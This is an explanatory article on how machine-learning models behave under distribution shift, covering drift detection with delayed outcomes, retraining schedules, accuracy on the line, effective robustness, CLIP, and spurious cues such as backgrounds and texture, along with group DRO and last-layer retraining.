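By a common rule of thumb, population stability index values below 0.1 indicate a minor shift and values above 0.25 a serious one. Another option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With hundreds of thousands of records, it flags differences too small to matter.

An input alarm doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. The blood-culture tool, for example, stayed accurate when its patients changed. A fall in accuracy without any change in the inputs is more dangerous. When surgery becomes safer, the same kinds of patients arrive with the same records, so input tests detect nothing while the risk score overstates everyone's risk. Detecting this directly requires outcomes, although some methods try to estimate accuracy without them. Outcomes can also mislead if the model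 influences them, as Epic's sepsis alerts may have done to a small extent.

### How delayed labels postpone detection

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions a day with a 10% error rate, and one day the rate jumps to 15%. Staff check the rate each week, on 700 cases. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/700), or 1.1 percentage points, and a usual alarm limit is three standard errors above normal, here 13.4%. In a full week at the new rate, the measured error rate exceeds this limit about 88% of the time. The table shows when the outcomes for the first such week are complete.

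| Delay before the outcome is known | Earliest full week of outcomes | Predictions made by then | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 7 | 700 | 35 |
| 30 days (readmission) | Day 37 | 3,700 | 185 |
| 90 days (death after surgery) | Day 97 | 9,700 | 485 |
| 365 days (loan default) | Day 372 | 37,200 | 1,860 |

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 12%, a single week of data triggers the alarm about 13% of the time. Pooling four weeks lowers the limit to 11.7% and raises the chance of an alarm to about 69%, but adds three weeks to every row of the table.

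An error rate calculated from only the outcomes that arrive early would be misleading, because those outcomes are all readmissions. A readmission on day 5 is known on day 5, but staff must wait until day 30 to confirm that a patient was not readmitted.

### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Retraining on a schedule, say every quarter, is simple and corrects slow drift that never triggers an alarm, but a sudden change just after an update leaves the model wrong for months. Retraining on an alarm responds to sudden changes, but only as fast as the outcomes arrive, and false alarms accumulate. If the alarm goes off when a measure moves more than three standard errors in either direction, a stable measure triggers a false alarm in about 0.27% of checks. A system that checks 100 input variables every week would produce one roughly every four weeks.

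The two approaches work best together, with a schedule for slow drift and alarms that prompt staff to investigate before they retrain. A broken data feed needs repair, a uniform change in risk needs recalibration, and a temporary shock may need only a warning to users until it passes. Retraining is worthwhile when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed permanently and enough new cases exist to learn from. Before replacing the old model, staff should also compare it with the new one on the most recent cases with known outcomes, which are already three months old for a score that predicts death within 90 days.

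## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data?

Accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on shifted data closely. When researchers train many models on the same data and plot each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on familiar data, the points usually fall near a single line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Few training methods lift a model above the line, and only training on more varied data has done so on several natural shifts. The pattern breaks down on some shifts, such as tumour slides from a new hospital. In 2025, researchers also found large groups of images on which the models that do best on familiar data tend to do worst, even though average accuracy over all the images follows the usual line.

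### Thousands of models near one line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on one, then measured in-distribution (ID) accuracy on held-out data from that source and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on the other dataset. They then plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

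They also rescaled both axes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line between raw accuracies can hold only over a limited range. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 76% becomes 0.71 and 90% becomes 1.28. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as large as the step from 50% to 51%, which fits the experience that the last few errors are the hardest to remove.

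The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, computed on the rescaled axes. If every model lay exactly on the line, R² would be 1.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories drawn from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
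| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam), after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam), from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, training time or regularisation (settings that discourage overfitting) moved it along the line but not off it. Training on a random fraction of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the data, had the same effect. Where such a line holds, developers choosing between models trained on the same data can pick the one with the best ID accuracy. They still need labelled OOD data to locate the line, although agreement between models can sometimes replace the labels.

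On Camelyon17, the tumour-slide dataset, ID and OOD accuracy do not follow such a line. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, though strong data augmentation reduced it. Miller and colleagues suspected that the spread arose because many patches from one slide or hospital look alike, so a large test set contains few distinct examples. When they imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few images, OOD accuracy became more variable. A developer who picked a tumour detector by its ID accuracy could therefore choose one of the worst at the new hospital.

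### Why the older theory misses the line

In the older theory, the gap between ID and OOD accuracy is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy may score anywhere from 60% to 100% on the new data, and a model with 80% may score anywhere from 50% to 100%, so the bound does not determine which will do better. It makes OOD accuracy predictable only when the distance is tiny, which forces ID and OOD accuracy to be nearly equal, but Miller and colleagues found that OOD accuracy was predictable even when it was far below ID accuracy.

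They gave a simple model that produces such a line. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a list of d numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on μy with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum θ·x and predicts its sign. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), which on the probit scale is the distance from the class centre to the decision boundary, in standard deviations.

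The shift moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the spread from σ to γσ. Substituting these values gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

The term with slope α/γ defines a line that is the same for every classifier. The other term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should score about 81.5% on the shifted data, and one with 98% should score about 92.5%.

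The argument depends on Δ being independent of θ. An attacker who has seen the classifier can choose Δ to point against θ, which makes the small term large. This is one reason accuracy under attack does not follow the line. Ordinary models with high ID accuracy have almost no adversarial robustness, while adversarially trained models have some. Pretraining can also break the independence, but in a way that improves accuracy under shift. If the extra data contain information about Δ, the classifier may land above the line.

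The model also explains one of the exceptions. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equal noise in every direction changes the shape of their spread as well as its size, and the model then predicts no line. On CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 when Miller and colleagues used noise with the same covariance as the images (the same pattern of variation across directions). But the model covers only two classes and linear classifiers, its line has no intercept, and it does not explain why fog, which also changes the spread of the data, leaves the line almost intact.

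### Effective robustness

If better ID accuracy brings better OOD accuracy anyway, a training method can look as if it makes models robust when it only makes them more accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the OOD accuracy that a model achieves beyond what its ID accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. Suppose that on the probit scale the line has slope 1 and intercept −0.35. A model with 76% ID accuracy has a probit value of 0.71. Subtracting 0.35 leaves 0.36, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of about 64% on the shifted data. If the model scores 70% on that data, its effective robustness is about 6 points. An ordinary model would need about 81% ID accuracy to reach 70%.

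The drop from in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is a poor substitute for effective robustness. Two ordinary models on the same line both have an effective robustness of zero, but the one with 50% ID accuracy loses 14 points and the one with 90% loses 8.

Effective robustness can also mislead. Miller and colleagues pointed out that a model rises above the line if it answers some questions at random. For example, if an ordinary model with 90% ID and 82.4% OOD accuracy on a 1,000-category task guesses on a fifth of the images, its scores fall to about 72% and 65.9%. The line predicts 59.2% OOD accuracy for a model with 72% ID accuracy, so guessing gives the model an effective robustness of almost 7 points. Taori and colleagues guard against this by also reporting relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes, which here is −16.5 points. A useful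 method should score above zero on both.

### Which methods beat the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 86 models whose developers had tried to make them robust. Most of those methods gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Adversarially trained models gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, but the ResNet-50 models among them had a relative robustness of −8.5 points there, meaning they were less accurate than the ordinary versions. Robustness to artificial changes was also a poor guide to robustness on natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

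More varied training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images gained nothing (−0.23 points). Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and sculptures. There, extra data added up to 29.1 points, and a combination of augmentation methods added 11.2.

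More training data alone does not seem to improve effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet, ranging from a half to a thirty-second of its images, and on fewer of its categories, and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not change. They could not test whether datasets larger than ImageNet have a different effect.

Methods designed for new settings have had similar trouble. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for domain generalisation, in which a model might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. Across 45,900 trained networks, covering nine methods and seven datasets, ordinary training did as well as the eight alternatives or better.

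Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published averages on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used careful data augmentation and a larger network than most earlier work, so this comparison is less informative. The result does suggest that many special methods had looked good against weak baselines.

They also found that papers often did not explain how they had chosen settings such as the learning rate. A developer with no data from the new domain must choose these settings by accuracy on the known domains, or by leaving out one known domain at a time. Choosing them by accuracy on the test domain gives the method information it would not have in use. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that both this practice and pretraining on ImageNet may leak information about the test data.

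*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still cites this finding, but it may depend on the kind of shift. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), special methods have an advantage over ordinary training when the shortcut is simple and changes sharply, as with the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The advantage is smaller when the differences are subtle and spread over many features, as in much of DomainBed. Even on a simple shortcut, the advantage shrinks with more data. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, a method aimed at the colour beat ordinary training by 5.5 points with 500 training images and by 1.5 points with 2,000.

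Larger networks do not usually have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy than their in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of gradually increasing image changes, found that larger models in one family of vision transformers lost less accuracy. But once the effect of ID accuracy was removed, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was slightly negative (−0.36), so size helped only by raising ID accuracy. Language researchers now make similar corrections. For example, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the effect of in-domain performance before testing whether a model that copes with one new dataset also copes with another.

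### Why CLIP did better

OpenAI's CLIP was the first model to be far more accurate on many natural shifts than the trend among earlier models predicted. Standard ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested the possible causes separately.

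To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images with their captions, as in CLIP's training, and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. The two fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. These models were weak, with at most about 32% accuracy on ImageNet from captions alone, so captions might still improve robustness at larger scale. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with OpenAI's trained text encoder, which raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

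They then took a set of 15 million Flickr images, on which CLIP training does produce robustness, and removed most of the language. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then trained it to classify 1.7 million of them, using category names that appeared in the captions as labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

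Changing the text prompts that describe each category had no more effect on robustness than mixing in random answers. Training objectives similar to CLIP's, which match related pairs of inputs, brought little or no robustness when other researchers used them on ImageNet. Dataset size alone was also an unlikely cause, since models trained on random subsets of a dataset all lie on one line. The remaining explanation was the mix of images in the training data. Captions matter indirectly, because they let developers collect very varied images without paying people to label them. Web images can reasonably be described as "more diverse", but Fang and colleagues compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity by itself, so it is unclear which property of the mix is responsible.

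### How fine-tuning can lose the gain

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a particular task. It usually raises accuracy on that task, but it can move the model back towards the line. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues found in 2021 that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

Miller and colleagues similarly found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 lay on the same line as networks trained only on CIFAR-10. When they skipped fine-tuning and restricted an ImageNet network's answers to CIFAR-10's categories, its results lay on a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. Fine-tuning probably removes this difference by teaching the network patterns that help on CIFAR-10 in particular. But on the camera traps, fine-tuned ImageNet networks still followed a different line from networks trained from scratch,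 perhaps because ImageNet's photographs show animals from more viewpoints than fixed cameras do.

### Comparing models that learned from different data

Effective robustness is easiest to interpret when all the models learned from the same data. Web-scale models may have trained on images like those in the shifted test sets. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings and other renditions from a web collection, trained CLIP models on the remaining natural photographs, and found that much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on seeing similar styles in training. This weakens the case that CLIP generalises to new styles. It does not explain CLIP's smaller drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which consists of ordinary photographs, although some of those photographs may be in the web data. Tests that use distortions rare on the web, such as LAION-C, reduce the overlap with training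 data.

Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage on ImageNet's own test set, which raises the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for them and so lowers their effective robustness. In the worked example above, an ImageNet-trained model with 81% ID accuracy and a web-trained model with 76% both score 70% on the shifted data. The web-trained model has 6 points of effective robustness and the ImageNet-trained model has none, but a user who cares only about the shifted data has no reason to prefer either.

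Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks that had trained on neither CIFAR-10 nor its rebuilt version. These networks lost less accuracy between the two sets than networks trained on CIFAR-10, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from losing the advantage of familiar data. Their accuracy still dropped, so the rebuilt images are also harder for these networks, although people score about the same on both sets.

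### Do benchmarks that show the line test for shortcuts?

Models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, even though a shortcut should raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern reflects a flaw in the benchmarks, because the shortcuts in them still work on the shifted data.

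In an invented example, one model identifies birds by their shape and is right 80% of the time everywhere. Another uses only the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the training images. If the background still matches in 85% of the shifted images, the background model is more accurate on both familiar data (95% to 80%) and shifted data (85% to 80%). This fits the linear trend, and a benchmark with this kind of shift ranks the model that uses the shortcut higher. If the background matches in only 60% of the shifted images, the shape model is more accurate on them.

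In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. In an earlier related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the condition was that the spurious correlation reverses, or weakens enough, outside the training data. Most of the leading benchmarks that the 2025 team examined still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for datasets in which an event such as a pandemic has disrupted the usual correlations. According to Stanford HAI, the team also advises against averaging results over several datasets, because the average can hide the one that matters.

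The argument is sound for its stated purpose, because a benchmark on which shortcuts still improve accuracy cannot show that a method avoids them. It is less informative about how common harmful shortcuts are. Researchers who choose datasets because the line fails will, by design, find shifts on which models with high ID accuracy do worse, while a developer facing an unknown shift also needs to know how often such shifts occur. The line can also fail for other reasons, as it did with Gaussian noise, so its absence does not prove that a benchmark measures reliance on shortcuts. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that even tests built around shortcuts often differ on which method is best.

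### Images on which the better models do worse

In the bird example, the background model wins on average when 85% of the backgrounds match, but it is always wrong on the other 15% of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched real benchmarks for groups of images like that 15%. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

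1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data, and record each one's ID accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each OOD image correctly.
3. Give each OOD image a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights step by step until the selected images have the lowest possible correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. A penalty keeps the selection at a chosen size.
4. Measure the correlation on the selected images with models that played no part in the selection.

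The table shows the largest selection on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Task | All OOD examples | Largest selection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | Tumour in tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
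| Terra Incognita | Animals at camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all the new images but −0.60 on the selected 55,000. Models with better overall scores did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest. A hospital that chose a model by its average score could therefore choose one that performs poorly on these patients.

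With enough images to choose from freely, a search can produce almost any correlation in the models it used. The new models in step 4 guard against this, because the negative correlation should have vanished in them if the selection had only exploited quirks of particular models. It weakened but persisted even when the new models had entirely different architectures, for example when the search used ResNets and the test used vision transformers. A rank correlation, which outlying models affect less, gave a similar result.

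Salaudeen and colleagues also compared other ways of choosing images. With random selections, the correlation stayed strongly positive. Selecting the images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so OODSelect's images were not simply the hardest ones. Selecting the images least similar to the training data, as measured with CLIP, did not reproduce the negative correlations either.

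These controls show that the selected images share something that affects many models, but not that it is a shortcut. Wrong labels could have the same effect. In a binary task, a model that classifies a mislabelled image correctly is marked wrong, so better models score lower on those images. Random label errors across the whole dataset would not explain the result, since it did not appear on the most misclassified images, but differences in how hospitals label images might.

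A selection of 55,000 X-rays can have a correlation of −0.60 even if all models do about equally well on many of the images, as long as better models do worse on a smaller number of them. Correlation also measures how closely the points follow a trend, not how steep the trend is, so it can't be used to work out how many patients a better model would misdiagnose.

Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not images, so the results do not show whether a new batch of X-rays from the same hospitals would contain a similar group. To use the finding, a hospital would need to recognise the affected patients in advance. Clinical records make that feasible for the X-rays, but it is harder for other datasets. When the team asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected images apart, the answers were inconsistent, and one described images from VLCS, a set of everyday photographs,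 as X-rays.

Vision-language models not trained specifically on these tasks showed no reversal, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 on the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness. Either both test sets were unfamiliar to these models or both were already in their training data, so the experiment did not compare familiar images with shifted ones.

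## Which misleading cues do models learn to rely on?

Models learn to rely on any cue that correlates with the label in their training data, and when there are several, they tend to rely on the simplest. In images, that cue is often the background. An influential 2018 experiment found that image networks also favour texture over shape, whereas people favour shape, but newer work attributes part of that result to the design of the test. Networks often also learn the features that define the class but give them too little weight, so retraining only the last layer on balanced data can recover much of the lost accuracy.

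### Why simple cues win

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* and related work call this preference simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites several studies in which networks learned simple functions before complex ones. The usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, helps explain why they may not go on to learn the complex ones. Each example pulls on the network's output with a strength of 1 − p. On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, p starts at about 0.5 for every image. Once the network has learned to associate water with waterbirds, p may reach 0.99 for the images that fit this rule, so their pull drops from 0.5 to 0.01. The images that break the rule still pull hard, but they make up only 240 of the 4,795 images, few enough for a large network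 to fit one by one.

Networks' preference for simple features can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments on artificial data in which one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time. Several other features predicted it perfectly, but only with a more complicated rule, because the two classes alternated in seven bands along each one. Small networks used only the simple feature and so had a 5% error rate. Changing the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

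Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. If the classes are linearly separable along one direction in the input, the network depends mainly on that direction, however many complex features are available. The theorem does not cover deep networks, but Morwani and colleagues found that models trained on Waterbirds also depended on only a few directions in the input.

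### High average accuracy, low worst-group accuracy

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reported the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on each of the four groups in Waterbirds.

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

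The network's overall accuracy was 85.8% on the test set, where the backgrounds are balanced. Weighting the four groups' accuracies by their shares of the training data gives an average of 97.0%, which is the figure a developer would see if they tested only on held-out data with the same mix of groups as the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups, but only 60% of test images in its worst group. This suggests that it had memorised the rare images. Kumar tested for memorisation by blurring the training images. The predicted label changed for about 70% of the images in the two rare groups, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% in the two common ones. We would expect this if the network had memorised the rare images. But blurring also removes the bird's fine detail while leaving the colour of the lake or forest, so the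 result could also arise if the network had learned general bird features and used them only when the background was misleading.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made texture the best-known candidate for a misleading cue with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which combine information from small patches into larger patterns. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but these look so unlike photographs that the change of style could explain the gap. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin.

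They made these 1,280 conflict images by style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, using 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. The source pictures covered 16 categories, and all four tested networks had classified every one correctly. Ten people and the four networks then assigned each conflict image to one of the 16 categories. The researchers told the participants that there was no right answer.

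Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network that gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 480 that match neither therefore has a shape bias of 200/800, or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

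ImageNet may teach models to rely on texture because local detail is enough to do well on it. A network that could use only 9 × 9 pixel patches still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these images, the patch network's score fell to 10.0%.

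A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture did not prevent the network from using shape. It also handled most distortions better, but did worse on blurred images. Training on photographs and repainted images together lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gains to the use of shape, which noise and snow disturb less than texture.

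### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the experiments with conflict images. The transferred texture also carried colour and fragments of shape. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

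They instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts. A filter smoothed away texture while keeping edges, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

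| Observer | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling the pieces leaves their texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should still have performed well. But the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape. Better training of the same architecture reduced that reliance to near the level of an ordinary vision transformer, which weakens the idea that transformers favour shape by design. CLIP's results were the closest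 to those of people.

Comparing columns is harder than comparing rows because the changes differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the texture filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced the networks' accuracy more. Even with this mild filter, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%, so it still depended more on texture than they did. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may lower a network's accuracy for reasons other than the loss of shape.

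The most useful cue also depends on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds, medical models relied more on colour, and aerial and satellite models relied more on texture. Fields and housing estates often have a distinctive texture but no typical outline, so texture may be a core feature for recognising them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the measure. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. When CNNs could choose any category, they named the shape in an average of 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%, which corresponds to a shape bias of about 16%. When the choice was restricted, the averages were 20% and 30%, which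 corresponds to about 40%.

Many of the textures were also hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the cues in the conflict images, agreement beyond chance was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore have seemed to prefer shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures. The difference originally found between people and early CNNs still holds in weaker form, but a single shape-bias score summarises it poorly.

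### Does shape bias make a network robust?

Training on repainted images raised shape bias and robustness together, but it also exposed the network to much more varied images, so either the shape bias or the variety could have caused the robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these explanations by training networks on edge maps, which keep outlines but contain no texture. On 400 conflict images, the edge-trained network gave 155 shape answers, compared with 144 for the one trained on repainted images and 63 for an ordinary one. Only training on repainted images consistently improved robustness to corruptions.

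The best training images for robustness laid a repainted edge map over the original photograph. They kept the natural texture and greatly reduced shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles cause the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. Their experiments used 20 ImageNet categories and a small network, but a test on the full dataset agrees. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compared versions of ResNet-50:

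| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Repainted images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then photographs again | 20.5% | 76.8% | 42.3% |

The network in the last row was more accurate than the ordinary one on corrupted images, though its shape bias was practically the same. Burgert and colleagues also cite work that found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

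### Training for the worst group

If developers know which cue is misleading, they can label the groups it creates and train for the worst one. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does this by giving each group a weight that rises with its loss. In the version of Sagawa and colleagues, training starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss L.
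2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηL), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update the network on the example, with the size of the update scaled by the group's weight.

As an invented example with η = 1, suppose four groups each start with a weight of 25% and have losses of 0.1, 0.9, 1.5 and 0.1. After each weight is adjusted once, the weights are about 12%, 27%, 49% and 12%. The group with the highest loss now has the most influence, until its loss falls and another group overtakes it.

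Group DRO can fail completely when applied to a large network with the usual settings. Such a network eventually fits every training example, so all the groups have a loss near zero and no group stands out. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by stopping training early or penalising large parameters, which kept the network from fitting every training example. They also added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant, because small groups are easier to memorise. The table gives worst-group accuracy with tuned settings.

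| Dataset | Misleading cue | Ordinary training | Fixed extra weight for small groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Gender | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Words such as "never" | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negations are more common in the contradictions. Fixed weights failed there because they put too much emphasis on the rarest group, and the network fitted the others badly. Group DRO reduced average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%.

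### Retraining only the last layer

A typical classifier has many layers that turn an image into a list of features, and a last layer that computes a weighted sum of those features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network normally, then discarded the last layer and kept the rest fixed. They built a small balanced dataset by keeping every example of the smallest group and randomly dropping examples from the other groups until all were the same size. They trained a new last layer on this dataset, using logistic regression with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeated the balancing and last-layer training ten times with different samples and averaged the weights.

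Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Since the features had not changed, the ordinary network must already have contained enough information about the birds, but its last layer had given the background too much weight.

A second experiment supports this explanation. A network trained on Waterbirds reached 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained only on images where the background matched the bird scored 38.4% on the usual test and 94.0% on grey backgrounds. These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which probably taught them much about birds.

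Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image below. The lower image always determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, retraining only the last layer let a network use the lower image almost as well as a network trained on that image alone. When the digit matched in every training picture, the original networks misclassified all the test pictures where it didn't match. Retraining the last layer still recovered the harder cue when the lower image was another digit or an item of clothing, but worked much less well when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

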